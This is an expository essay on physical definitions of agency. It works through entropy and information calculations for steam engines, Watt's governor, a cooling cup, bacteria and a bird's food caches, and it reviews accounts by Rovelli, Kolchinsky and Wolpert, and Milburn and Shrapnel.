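# Telling agents apart from steam engines and other non-equilibrium systems by irreversibility and information use

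## Why a steam engine is a hard case for physical definitions of agency

An agent, in the loosest sense shared by biologists, physicists and philosophers, is a system that acts on its surroundings toward some end. People, dogs and foraging bacteria are the usual examples. A physical definition of agency is meant to identify such systems by measurable properties of matter and energy, without first settling whether they have minds. Two properties recur in proposed definitions. An agent runs irreversibly, which means roughly that a film of it played backward would show something that never happens, and it uses information about its surroundings.

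A definition of agency that requires only irreversibility and correlation, without making either more precise, admits a bacterium, which burns sugar, gives off heat and swims up a chemical gradient toward food. But it also admits a steam engine, which burns fuel and gives off heat, and whose cylinder pressure varies with the state of its boiler, so that measuring one gives information about the other. It admits a candle flame, which consumes wax and leans with the draught, and a hurricane, which draws heat from a warm ocean and varies in strength with the ocean's temperature. A good definition should admit the bacterium and exclude the other three.

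One could accept that result. In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli describes a broad usage in which anything that affects a second system is an agent, such as wind that compresses a mass of air or a meteorite that strikes the Moon. That usage is harmless, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what bacteria have and meteorites lack. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes the same objection to a slightly narrower usage. If an observer may ascribe agency wherever some state looks preferred, the concept can no longer be used to tell systems apart, because even a pendulum has a preferred state at the bottom of its swing.

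### Entropy, equilibrium and the structures between

Coarse-graining means describing a system by a few large-scale variables and ignoring the rest. If you toss four coins and report only the number of heads, "four heads" fits one arrangement of the coins and "two heads" fits six. The entropy of the report is the logarithm of the number of arrangements that fit it, which is zero bits for four heads and log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, for two. For a gas, the report consists of quantities like temperature and volume, and the arrangements are the positions and velocities of all the molecules. Physicists usually give entropy in joules per kelvin (J/K), where one bit is about 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K. According to Rovelli, the large-scale, or macroscopic, variables are the ones we have access to and whose course we can roughly predict without knowing the others, so "large-scale" doesn't just mean big.

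If the four coins start as all heads, shaking them soon produces a mix of heads and tails. A shake turns a mix back into four heads only one time in sixteen. With 10²² molecules instead of four coins, the reverse effectively never happens, which is why everyday processes run in one direction. Equilibrium is the state reached when this drift toward more mixed arrangements has finished. A cup of coffee at room temperature is in equilibrium with the room because no net heat flows between them and large-scale properties such as temperature no longer change.

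While the coffee is still hot, entropy rises. Suppose the cup, at 350 K, gives 300 J of heat to a room at 300 K, and both are large enough that their temperatures hardly move. The cup loses 300/350, or 0.86 J/K, and the room gains 300/300, or 1.00 J/K. The extra 0.14 J/K is the entropy production, the entropy that the process adds to system and surroundings together. Gaspard (2025), in *From the thermodynamics of irreversible processes to dissipative structures and active matter*, sets out the general bookkeeping for a system that exchanges energy or matter with its surroundings:

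dS = dₑS + dᵢS, with dᵢS ≥ 0.

Here dS is the change in the system's entropy, dₑS is the part that crosses the boundary, and dᵢS is the part that irreversible processes inside the system produce. The second law of thermodynamics constrains only dᵢS, which cannot be negative. It is zero for a reversible process and positive for friction, heat conduction, diffusion or a chemical reaction running in one direction. Because dₑS can have either sign, a system can become more orderly as long as it exports more entropy than it produces.

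That loophole makes the problem hard. A non-equilibrium system is one that a flow of energy or matter keeps from settling into equilibrium, and some of these systems organise themselves. When a thin layer of fluid is heated gently from below, heat moves upward by conduction and the fluid stays still. Once the temperature difference passes a threshold, the fluid starts to circulate in regular rolls, known as Bénard cells, which last as long as the heating does. Physicists call such patterns dissipative structures, and Gaspard lists both convection and chemical clocks as examples. A hurricane is broadly similar at a scale of hundreds of kilometres, with free energy (energy available to do work) flowing from warm ocean to cold upper air.

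"Keeps itself orderly by exporting entropy" sounds like a description of life, but it also describes Bénard cells, the convection patterns that form in a pan of heated oil. Some theorists welcome this continuity. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) explains Bénard cells as the arrangement that carries heat most effectively under the given constraints, and holds that intelligent behaviour arises "in the exact same sense". It adds that intelligent agents develop internal predictive structure, which lets them reach pathways that simpler systems cannot. On this account, predictive structure rather than dissipation distinguishes the agent from the oil. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) draws a sharper distinction by comparing a campfire with a bacterium. Both dissipate a great deal of energy, but they differ in how much of the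 work drives the system toward an organised, improbable configuration and how much is wasted in futile cycling.

Information needs the same care. Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one system's state tells you about another's. Say a draught comes from the left or the right equally often, and a candle flame always leans away from it. Before looking at the flame you are one bit short of knowing the draught's direction; after looking you are short of nothing, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If flicker makes the flame lean the wrong way one time in ten, looking at it still leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and the mutual information drops to 0.53 bits. In symbols,

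I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X|Y) is what remains of it, on average, once Y is known. The quantity is symmetric: the draught tells you exactly as much about the flame as the flame tells you about the draught. Nothing in the formula marks one of them as the user of the information.

Correlation of this kind also arises very easily. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, call it syntactic information, meaning correlation without regard to what, if anything, it means for the system. They observe that it generally builds up whenever physical systems come into contact. For example, a rock in a field is warm when the sun has been out, so its temperature is correlated with the recent weather. They want a theory that applies to rocks, hurricanes and bacteria alike. They class Bénard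 cells as "passive" structures, which appear whenever the boundary conditions are right, unlike organisms, which respond differently to different surroundings.

### One cycle of the engine

A steam engine takes heat from a hot boiler, turns part of it into work and releases the remainder to something colder. Suppose that in one cycle it draws 1,000 J at 450 K, does 100 J of work and releases 900 J at 300 K. At the end of the cycle the engine is back in its starting state, so its own entropy has not changed. Work carries no entropy. The whole account therefore lies in the two heat flows:

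entropy production = 900/300 − 1,000/450 = 3.00 − 2.22 ≈ 0.78 J/K.

Dividing the entropy increase by 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K per bit gives about 8 × 10²² bits. These bits measure how much more information about the molecules in the engine's surroundings is now missing from the large-scale description. The engine has not learned or stored them. They are easy to confuse with the single bit that a flame carries about a draught, and a definition of agency that treats the two as the same will imply that a steam engine takes in an enormous amount of information.

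In principle, a better engine could avoid producing any of the 0.78 J/K of entropy. In 1824 Sadi Carnot worked out the limit on what any heat engine can do, and Rudolf Clausius later restated the result as a theorem, which Gaspard quotes. An engine must always pass some of the heat it takes in to the colder body, and the smallest fraction it can pass on depends only on the two temperatures. Here the minimum is 1,000 × 300/450, or 667 J, which leaves 333 J for work. An engine that reached this limit would produce no entropy. The table compares it with the real engine and with a plain metal bar that conducts the same heat and does no work.

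| | Metal bar | Real engine | Ideal engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat drawn at 450 K | 1,000 J | 1,000 J | 1,000 J |
| Work done | 0 J | 100 J | 333 J |
| Heat released at 300 K | 1,000 J | 900 J | 667 J |
| Entropy the hot side loses | 2.22 J/K | 2.22 J/K | 2.22 J/K |
| Entropy the cold side gains | 3.33 J/K | 3.00 J/K | 2.22 J/K |
| Entropy production | 1.11 J/K | 0.78 J/K | 0 J/K |

The real engine does 233 J less work than the ideal one. This lost work equals the entropy production multiplied by the lower temperature (0.78 J/K × 300 K), so entropy production measures how much possible work was lost. No actual engine has zero entropy production, because it would have to run infinitely slowly, without friction and without any heat crossing a temperature gap. Every working steam engine is therefore irreversible, and so is every living bacterium. But the metal bar has the largest entropy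 production of the three columns, and nobody would propose it as an agent.

### What the governor adds

Without regulation, a steam engine speeds up when its load drops and slows down when the load grows. Mill owners wanted a steady speed, so in the 1780s James Watt fitted his engines with a governor. Maxwell's 1868 paper *On Governors*, which began the mathematical study of these devices, defines a governor as a part of a machine that keeps the machine's speed nearly constant despite changes in the driving power or the resistance.

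Watt's governor has two heavy balls on hinged arms that hang from an upright spindle. Gears tie the spindle to the engine's flywheel, so it turns in proportion to the engine's speed. When a miller disengages a millstone and the engine begins to race, the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and upward, and a linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve. Less steam reaches the cylinder and the engine slows. If the load grows, the balls sink and the valve opens. The governor responds only to the spindle's speed and moves only the valve. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg, 2020) points out that the device's physical properties, and so indirectly the engineer who built it, set the engine speed at which the valve starts to close.

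In Watt's design, extra driving power still makes the engine run a little faster, though much less so than it would without the device. Maxwell called regulators with this defect "moderators". In the strict sense, he reserved "governor" for devices that keep adjusting the resistance as long as the speed differs from its normal value.

A simple argument against counting an engine without a governor as an agent is that, although it has correlations with its surroundings, no part of it registers a condition and adjusts the engine's behaviour in response. That argument fails once a governor is fitted. The height of the governor's balls carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve moves in response to that height, which keeps the engine at a particular speed despite disturbances. A biologist could describe how a bacterium steers in nearly the same words. Yet at a given speed and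 load, an engine with a governor can draw the same heat, do nearly the same work and produce nearly the same entropy as one without. The entropy figure of 0.78 J/K therefore does not capture whatever brings the governed engine closer to agency.

Several standard definitions of an agent count such devices as agents. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) cites the best-known AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which sorts agents into five kinds. The simplest are reflex agents, which follow fixed rules such as "if this condition holds, do that". A thermostat is a standard example, and a governor regulates speed much as a thermostat regulates temperature. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) starts from a stricter definition from the philosophy of biology, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs to its inputs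 in pursuit of that goal. Even under this definition, the paper concludes that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on the frame of reference one chooses.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a test that looks stricter. Informally, a system is an agent if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow through a pipe fails, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider. Watt's governor seems to fail too. If the linkage were reversed so that rising balls opened the valve, the balls would still rise with speed and the engine would run away. But a single bacterium may also fail. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant that senses the direction of food and swims away from it, and such a cell need not ever correct its direction. Natural selection may correct the fault over generations, but an engineer may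 also correct the governor, and it is not obvious why only one of those repairs should count.

### Energy in agent foundations

None of the definitions just described mentions energy. This is typical of agent foundations, a branch of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical theory of what agents are and how they reason. The field developed around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and much of its discussion takes place on the web forum LessWrong. A post there, *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure*, describes the usual picture of an agent, which doesn't include energy, entropy or temperature. The agent has a boundary with channels through which information enters and leaves. It uses the incoming information to update a model of the world, then picks the output that scores best.

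The post gives two reasons why researchers have been comfortable with the gap. The first is that their models of the world are general enough to include energy if someone wants to add it. The second is that one can think of the brain as a pilot and the body as its vehicle, which makes energy just another part of the outside world. The post objects that a model built on information alone provides no way to tell what matters. In a film of moving cubes, for example, most of the information may concern scratches and odd lighting, while a few numbers describe how the cubes move. Yet the cubes hold far more energy than the scratches or the light. People also have muscles and eat food, so they exchange energy as well as signals with the world.

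One commenter replied that the post should have focused on free energy, the energy available to do work, which exists only in low-entropy states. The oceans hold a vast amount of energy, but nearly all of it is unavailable. Similarly, when the engine's surroundings are at 300 K, 1,000 J of heat at 450 K can yield up to 333 J of work, while 1,000 J of heat at 300 K can yield none. The post's author accepted that free energy is especially important but doubted that it constrains people much, since most of them have electricity and food close at hand. That may be true of people in houses, but free energy does constrain a bacterium, whose supply can run out at any time.

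The commenter has the stronger argument about the physics, but the correction does not fix the definition of an agent. Flames, hurricanes and steam engines also run on free energy, so adding a free-energy budget to the input-output picture makes it more accurate for organisms without helping to distinguish them from engines. A follow-up post, *the causal backbone conjecture*, comes closer to what is missing. It proposes modeling the flow of limited resources and the entities that can shift that flow. Watt's governor is such an entity because a small force on a valve redirects a much larger flow of steam, but a boulder that rolls into a stream also qualifies because it diverts the water.

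People in the field therefore disagree about which systems are agents. In the comments on another LessWrong post, *We are confused about agency*, one participant asked which items on a long list were agents. The post's author called a thermostat "a very weak agent, or not an agent" but accepted a rocket that steers by continually estimating its own position. Another commenter excluded thermostats because they do not set their own goals. Another asked whether anyone could show, on theoretical grounds, that physics is not an agent, given that physical trajectories can be described as minimising a quantity called action.

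Attempts at a better definition fall into five groups. The first identifies agency with an irreversible choice among alternatives, which creates information and must produce entropy to do so. The second identifies it with the use of information that a system needs to survive, and the third with a system's maintenance of the parts and constraints it depends on to work. The fourth looks for an internal record of the world that guides what the system does. The fifth treats agency as a way of describing a system, so calling a governor an agent may be useful even if we learn nothing more about the governor by doing so.

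Physical definitions of agency differ on three points. The first is what irreversibility indicates about agency, given that the metal bar has more of it than the engine. The second is what information flow indicates. Information flow is the rate at which changes in one part of a system raise or lower that part's mutual information with another part, and physicists can calculate it for machines as well as for cells. The third is whether the information must benefit the system itself. The height of a governor's balls carries information that keeps the mill running at the speed its owner wants, but it is far from clear that the engine benefits.

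## Agency as an irreversible choice that creates information

When a person picks one of eight doors, a bystander who could not have predicted the choice gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information. Rovelli builds his account of agency around such choices and asks where this information comes from. He also asks how an agent can have alternatives when it is a physical system that obeys the same laws as everything else, and why choices affect the future and never the past when the elementary laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time.

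His answer about alternatives is that agency is partly a feature of our descriptions. A physicist who writes "if someone compresses the gas, it warms" doesn't care what led the person to push the piston, and could just as well write "whenever something compresses the gas, it warms". Conversely, we can always replace the "whenever" in a physical law with the free act of some agent. An agent, on this view, is the system whose physical links to the rest of the world we leave out of a given description.

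Rovelli distinguishes kinds of agent by what we assume about the reasons for their behaviour. An external agent is any system whose reasons we simply disregard, like the meteorite in a history of the Moon's surface. An internal agent runs on complex dynamics that we could reconstruct, and his example is a computer that controls a door. A random agent has genuinely probabilistic dynamics, which quantum theory can supply. An independent agent, such as a man deciding whether to open the door, has internal dynamics too complex for us to reconstruct. (He also lists a supernatural agent, which would obey neither deterministic nor probabilistic laws, and sees no interest in considering it.)

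The same object can be a different kind of agent to different people without changing physically. A steam engine is an external agent to a miller who only cares that the stones turn, and an internal agent to an engineer who has the drawings. The classification is therefore poor at distinguishing engines from organisms, since it depends as much on what we know as on what the object does. Most of Rovelli's later argument concerns independent agents, because he places human choice in that category.

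### Why choice points to the future

Suppose two balls collide elastically, with no energy lost to friction. If we hold the second ball's earlier motion fixed, its later motion would have been different without the collision. If we instead hold its later motion fixed, its earlier motion would have to have been different without the collision. Both statements follow equally from the laws of physics. We say the collision changed the future, rather than the past, because we remember the past and take it as given.

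Rovelli argues that perspective alone can't fully explain the direction of agency, because that explanation moves the puzzle from the balls to us. People really can reach different large-scale futures from the same large-scale past, and something physical has to explain why the reverse doesn't happen.

The only source Rovelli finds for the irreversibility of agency is the growth of entropy. Of the fundamental laws, only the second law of thermodynamics distinguishes past from future. It does so only for coarse-grained descriptions, and only because the universe started in a state of low entropy, an assumption philosophers of physics call the past hypothesis. So agency must be a large-scale phenomenon too. Rovelli formally describes an agent with N options as corresponding to N possible large-scale histories of the world, which coincide until the agent acts and differ afterwards. This is compatible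 with determinism because a vast number of microscopic arrangements fit the large-scale state before the act, and some lead to one history and some to another. The large-scale variables are usually enough to predict what happens next, but not during a choice, because small hidden differences then grow into large visible ones.

The philosopher Barry Loewer reached a similar view independently. In *The Consequence Argument Meets the Mentaculus* (2020), he responds to the old argument that we lack free will if determinism holds, because our acts then follow from the laws and the distant past, neither of which we control. His reply relies on a framework that he and David Albert call the Mentaculus. It derives several "arrows of time" from statistical mechanics, including an arrow of influence, which concerns what we can affect by acting. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the Asymmetry of Causation*,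 gives a reason why influence runs only one way. Given a low-entropy beginning, once the present large-scale state of the world is taken into account, what we do now is statistically independent of what happened before but still correlated with later events.

In *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*, Ebtekar (2021) argues that the second law alone cannot explain why memories inform us about the past. Rovelli's model supplements the second law with separate systems that take a long time to reach a common temperature.

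### The model, step by step

The model started as an account of memory. In *Memory and entropy* (2020), Rovelli imagines heavy balls flying about a room in which pendulums hang nearly at rest. Now and then a ball hits a pendulum, which swings until friction stops it. A widely swinging pendulum is evidence that a ball hit it recently, but no pendulum shows signs of a future hit. The pendulums hold these traces of the past only if the balls have more energy on average than the pendulums, collisions are rare enough that the two groups don't soon reach a common temperature, and a struck pendulum keeps swinging for a while.

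In the model of agency, the hot system becomes the agent, and the mark it leaves on the cold one becomes its act:

1. A hot body at temperature Tₐ sits in a world at a lower temperature T_w. Its heat capacity, the heat it gives up per degree of cooling, is C. The world consists of N parts, all with the same average energy E.
2. About once every t seconds the body touches one part at random. The contact is weak, so the body's thermalization time τ, roughly the time it needs to cool, is much longer than t. The parts of the world even out among themselves in much less than t.
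3. At each contact the body's temperature falls on average by the fraction t/τ, so it passes on heat Q = C·Tₐ·(t/τ).
4. One part now has energy E + Q and the others still have E. An observer could not have known beforehand which part it would be, and can now see which it is. That is a gain of log₂ N bits.
5. Heat has moved from hot to cold, so entropy has increased by

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/Tₐ = C·(t/τ)·(Tₐ − T_w)/T_w.

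Rovelli then argues that the information must come from somewhere, and that the increase in entropy is its only possible source. The amount of information therefore cannot exceed ΔS when both are in the same units. He does not derive this step from the microscopic dynamics, so the bound is only as strong as this argument.

Converting the units requires Boltzmann's constant, k = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ J/K. One bit corresponds to k ln 2, which is the figure of 9.6 × 10⁻²⁴ J/K used earlier for coins and engines. The bound on the number of options is then

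log₂ N < ΔS/(k ln 2).

Rovelli sets k to 1 for most of the derivation. He also omits the factor ln 2, about 0.69, which makes his version about 30 per cent stricter but does not affect the argument.

The least demanding choice is between two options. Because t/τ is small, even that choice requires

C·(Tₐ − T_w) ≫ k·T_w.

The left side is the agent's excess thermal energy. The right side is roughly the thermal energy that each independent motion in the world already has. The agent's excess must exceed this background for it to choose. If the two temperatures are equal, the bound allows only one option, so a world in complete equilibrium contains no agents, just as it contains no memories.

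### A cup of coffee passes

A cup holding a quarter of a litre of coffee has a heat capacity of about 1,000 J/K. Suppose the coffee is at 350 K, the room is at 293 K, and t/τ is 10⁻⁶. An ordinary cup loses heat continuously, so to fit the model the example idealises it as a flask that would take about four months to cool, with a leak that releases a pulse of heat every ten seconds.

Each pulse carries 1,000 × 350 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.35 J. The entropy increase is 0.35/293 − 0.35/350, or about 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ J/K. Dividing this by k ln 2 gives about 2 × 10¹⁹ bits. The cup may therefore choose among as many as 2^(2 × 10¹⁹) options, a number with about six billion billion digits.

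No room has that many. If we divide the air into a million parcels and each pulse warms one of them, the cup generates about 20 bits per pulse and produces about 10¹⁸ times as much entropy as the bound requires. The bound is very loose for any object large enough to see.

The third step of the model is rough because the body cools toward absolute zero instead of room temperature. In *Memory and entropy*, the two temperatures correctly converge. Applying that rule to the cup reduces the pulse to 0.057 J and the limit to about 3 × 10¹⁸ bits, so the cup still passes easily. The steam engine also passes, because its 0.78 J/K per cycle would be enough for 8 × 10²² bits and each puff of exhaust warms some parcels of air but not others.

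One objection is that none of this is choosing. A random transfer of heat determines which parcel of air warms, and the cup does not use the result. Whichever parcel the pulse warms, the cup loses 0.35 J and otherwise ends up in the same condition, so nothing about the cup could favour one outcome over another. The parcels also even out in temperature before the next pulse, which erases the result. Kolchinsky and Wolpert, who tie meaningful information to survival, would have no reason to count any of these bits as meaningful.

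The link with memory makes the difficulty worse. When a ball sets a pendulum swinging, the swing is both the pendulum's memory of the ball and the ball's action on the pendulum. Likewise, a lunar crater is both the Moon's record of a meteorite and the meteorite's action on the Moon. If every trace implies an agent, the model gives no way to distinguish agents from other causes.

The best defence of Rovelli is that he wanted to know how an entropy gradient could produce a choice directed toward the future, and where the information in a choice comes from, rather than how to tell agents apart from everything else. A simple model is an advantage for that purpose. If a hot body and a cold world already produce branching toward the future, there is no need to look for the direction of agency in minds or in exotic physics. His later *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) fits this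 reading. It describes life itself as a process that degrades free energy into heat faster, "like in a burning candle", which suggests that he is probably not trying to separate organisms from candles by their thermodynamics.

This defence succeeds for the direction of time, but Rovelli claims more than it supports. He writes that "these meagre ingredients are sufficient to model an agent". He also describes independent agency as unpredictable and irreversible, and says that it has a detectable effect on the world's future and produces information. The cup has all four features, so anyone who takes the list as a definition has to accept the cup as an independent agent.

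### The chess computer

When a computer plays chess, the program and the position determine its move. Someone who knows both can predict the move without any microscopic detail, so the large-scale description is complete and never branches. Rovelli classes the computer as an internal agent and writes that "there is no entropy production in the choice".

Taken literally, this is false of any real computer. A laptop that draws 30 W and computes for ten seconds releases 300 J into a room at about 300 K, which adds 1 J/K of entropy, or about 10²³ bits. A reasonable reading of Rovelli is that the choice itself generates no information and so requires no increase in entropy, while the heat comes from running the machine. But he also writes that choosing is irreversible and cannot happen without an increase in entropy. The two statements are consistent only if "choosing" in the second one means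 choosing in a way that the large-scale description cannot predict.

The cup's pulse scores 20 bits and the laptop's move scores zero, which is odd because only the laptop compares alternatives. In the *Princeton seminars*, Rovelli returns to such a laptop and stresses that it examines possible continuations of the game much as a human player does, although its behaviour is completely predictable. So he clearly distinguishes deliberation from unpredictability, but his count of bits measures only unpredictability.

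Rovelli's measure also depends on the observer. The laptop's move carries information for an opponent who doesn't know the program. A steam engine's governor generates no information in Rovelli's sense, because anyone who knows the engine's speed can predict the valve's position. By his measure, fitting a governor adds nothing to the engine's agency, and may reduce it by making the engine's speed easier to predict. An account meant to identify agents needs to count what the laptop and the governor do with the information they receive.

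### Agents that model their surroundings

Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti try to supply this in *A minimalist account of agency in physics* (2023) by defining an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment and uses the model in later interactions with it. They call Rovelli's account "weak" because, on their reading, it counts every system that interacts with another as an agent. That reading fits his external agents, and the observers in his interpretation of quantum mechanics, better than his independent agents, though the coffee cup shows that even independent agents are easy to find.

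To count as "modelling" its environment, a system only has to sort what it receives from it into categories. Barzegar and colleagues rank agents by complexity. The simplest agents only sort incoming data. The next have feedback loops in their internal processing, and those above them also consult stored records of their own past activity. The most complex agents construct situations they have never met and use them to prepare for the future. Even the simplest agent needs more than one degree of freedom (an independent way in which its state can vary) and the right kind of interaction between its parts.

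The paper is inconsistent about how simple an agent can be. In one passage, an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts. In another, a single electron would count if it could sort its interactions by position and spin and the result then affected its later behaviour. Barzegar and colleagues admit that this is counterintuitive. They reply that agency comes in degrees, and that whether something has parts depends on the theory we use to describe it. An atom is composite in one theory and a single unit in another, so it can be an agent under one description but not under the other.

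They also answer two opposite objections. The first is that the definition leaves out intention and perception. They reply that a naturalistic account has to begin without these, and that the higher levels can bring them back. The second is that the definition should include every interacting system. They reply that "agent" would then mean only "thing that interacts", which physics already has a word for. This second reply seems right to the extent that their own definition excludes some interacting systems.

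A steam engine with a governor probably counts as an agent, because the governor's spinning balls in effect sort speeds and the valve acts on the result. An engine without a governor has no such mechanism. Barzegar and colleagues even allow a body to do the modelling without a brain, as long as the body's activity varies with its surroundings.

The cup of coffee is harder to exclude than it should be, because at one point they describe the last requirement as "some correlation between previous information and successive evolution". The coffee meets that description, since its temperature reflects how cold the room has been and determines how much heat it gives off next. To exclude it, they would have to say what internal structure turns a correlation into a model, and they leave that mostly open.

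### The causal agent

A group at the University of Queensland gives a more specific list of an agent's parts. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) describes a "causal agent", a machine that learns which of its actions bring about which results. *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) develops the philosophical side, and the published version of the first paper (Milburn, Shrapnel and Evans, 2023) revises the physics. The group mainly wants to explain why causes precede effects for creatures like us, an interest it partly shares with Rovelli.

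An outside energy supply keeps the machine in a steady state far from equilibrium. This alone excludes the cup, which runs down. Milburn and Shrapnel credit Rovelli with stressing that agents need a world out of equilibrium, but add that in their own model external driving and dissipation maintain the agent.

The machine also has sensors and actuators. A sensor waits in a low-energy state until the world does work on it and pushes it into a higher one, whereas an actuator waits in a high-energy state and does work on the world as it drops to a lower one. Milburn and Shrapnel observe that each would turn into the other if time were reversed. This difference gives the agent its direction in time. Evans and colleagues explain that whatever the agent can learn about by acting must happen after its actuator fires and before its sensor responds. The agent can therefore affect only the future and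 learn only about the past.

In every version, an agent needs a learning machine as well as sensors and actuators. The learning machine is a physical device rather than a program. Its internal settings change until they capture how the sensor readings depend on the agent's actions. These settings are physical quantities such as voltages, and changing them gives off heat. The 2020 version adds a memory that stores readings and actions.

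In a simple example from Milburn and colleagues, a source fires particles at a small hill, choosing at first between high and low energy with equal probability. The low-energy particles roll back and trigger a sensor, while the high-energy ones cross the hill and take their energy with them. Whenever nothing comes back, feedback reduces the probability of firing at high energy by a fixed fraction. If that fraction is a tenth, the probability falls from 50 per cent to below 5 per cent after 22 losses. In this sense, the source has learned that low-energy particles return and high-energy ones don't. For a more general learning device, Milburn and colleagues derive that the change in average error at each training step is directly proportional to the change in average energy, and conclude that learning well and wasting little energy go together.

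In the example, the source saves energy because the feedback rule is part of its design. Milburn and colleagues suggest that the drive to use energy efficiently might follow from thermodynamics and evolution, but they don't show that it does. Milburn and Shrapnel also concede that their model is too simple to explain voluntary action, since their agent may pick its actions completely at random while it learns.

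The table compares the parts of a causal agent with those of the cup and the two engines.

| Part | Cooling cup | Bare engine | Governed engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven steady state | No, it runs down | Yes, while the fire burns | Yes, while the fire burns |
| Sensor | No | No | Yes, the spinning balls |
| Actuator | No, it gives off only heat | Yes, the piston | Yes, the piston and the valve |
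| Memory | No | No | Only the balls' present height |
| Learning machine | No | No | No |

The balls qualify as a sensor even by the thermodynamic test, since the spindle does work on them when it lifts them. The governed engine lacks a lasting record of past speeds and valve positions, and it has no means of changing its own response. Milburn and Shrapnel give the thermostat as an example of a hard-wired "reflex" from measurement to action, and a governor is another. They allow that an agent's actions could depend on its readings through such a reflex, but they assume a learning machine for the rest of the argument.

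That assumption excludes the governed engine, but it draws the line between agents and non-agents in a strange place. If an engineer replaced the fixed linkage with a controller that records its results and adjusts its own settings by trial and error, the engine would have every part in the table. A bacterium that inherits its response to sugar and never revises it would still lack one of those parts.

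## Agency as the use of information needed to survive

Kolchinsky and Wolpert call a system's information about its surroundings semantic if it affects how well the system goes on existing. They suggest that the more semantic information a system has, the more fully it counts as an autonomous agent. Their theory disregards how the system came by its responses, so a bacterium that finds food through an inherited response to sugar qualifies even though it has never learned anything. Rovelli has explored the same idea elsewhere, though his account of choice doesn't use it.

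Economists and engineers usually value information by how much it helps achieve a goal that they assign, such as profit for a trader. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that information valued in this way has meaning for whoever assigned the goal, and not necessarily for the system. Many philosophers of biology look to evolution instead. On their view, a small black spot is a sign of a fly to a frog because the frog's ancestors did well by snapping at such spots, which were usually flies. Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't rely on evolutionary history either, because they want a theory that also covers protocells, artificial organisms and samples from other planets, some of which have never undergone natural selection.

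### The scrambling test

To apply the theory, a scientist divides the world into a system and its environment and picks a length of time, τ. The scientist also needs an ensemble, a range of starting situations with a probability for each, because mutual information is defined over many possible cases. Finally, the scientist needs a viability function, which assigns a number to how well the system is keeping itself in existence.

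The test compares two futures. In one, the system and environment start with whatever correlations they actually have. In the other they start from an "intervened distribution", in which each has the same range of states as before but knowing one no longer tells you anything about the other. In symbols, scrambling replaces the joint probability p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). Everything then follows its normal dynamics until τ. The viability value of information is the difference:

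ΔV = V(actual, at τ) − V(scrambled, at τ).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert compare the value of information for rocks, hurricanes and birds. If you swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year than before, so their value of information is very low. If you move hurricanes to other places in the summer Caribbean, where the sea is still warm and the air above still cool, they are in much the same condition an hour later. Their value of information is also low, even though hurricanes, unlike rocks, depend on a constant flow of free energy. Birds that remember where they have hidden food around a forest have a high value of information, because if you put them in random environments, their memories no longer match the caches and more of them die within the year.

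The test also accounts for the symmetry of mutual information, by which a flame has as much information about the draught as the draught has about the flame. A bacterium swimming in a nutrient solution needs its correlations with the solution to survive, but the solution does not need them, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert attribute semantic information only to the bacterium.

### Viability as low entropy

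Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the system's Shannon entropy,

S = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

which extends the counting of arrangements to cases where some states are more probable than others. They choose it partly because very few arrangements of matter are alive. By one estimate that they cite, the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for each one that makes a living cell. If the bacterium's state is spread over a large share of those arrangements, it is almost certainly dead. Entropy also connects the theory to heat and work.

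But low entropy doesn't guarantee life, since a bird frozen solid also has low entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert add that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so entropy can't be used to detect one turning into the other. They consider using the probability that the system is in a viable state, but this requires a list of the viable states, which nobody has even for *E. coli*. Another candidate is the distance from thermal equilibrium, but this fails for Bénard cells, which have no equilibrium state to measure from because they sit between a hot surface and a cold one.

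There is some disagreement about whether the system or the scientist studying it determines what counts as viability. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025) describes viability as a property that emerges from the system's own dynamics, in contrast to a goal imposed from outside. Kolchinsky co-wrote that paper, but in 2018 he and Wolpert wrote that the scientist analysing the system determines the viability function. They defended the choice on the grounds that a viability function has to apply to any physical system, and that nearly every other goal requires staying in existence. They also hoped that someone might eventually derive the function from the system's dynamics. The 2018 description better fits the theory's later applications, which replace entropy as the measure of viability with quantities as different as a forager's lifetime and the area of a planet covered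 by daisies.

### A bird with two caches

Suppose a bird has two caches, only one of which still holds food, and uses one bit of memory to remember which. The bird has a 0.9 chance of surviving the winter if it goes to the right cache and a 0.1 chance if it goes to the wrong one. At the end of winter, a live bird counts as a single state, while a dead bird may be in any of 1,024 equally likely states, so death adds 10 bits of uncertainty about the bird's state.

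With its memory intact, the bird has a 0.9 chance of survival. Scrambling the memory makes it right only half the time, so the chance of survival falls to 0.5. The table also includes a bird that reads its memory backwards and always flies to the empty cache.

| | Memory intact | Memory scrambled | Memory read backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Uncertainty over alive or dead | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
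| Uncertainty over the state of a dead bird | 0.1 × 10 = 1 bit | 0.5 × 10 = 5 bits | 0.9 × 10 = 9 bits |
| Total entropy | 1.47 bits | 6 bits | 9.47 bits |
| Value of information | 4.53 bits | – | −3.47 bits |

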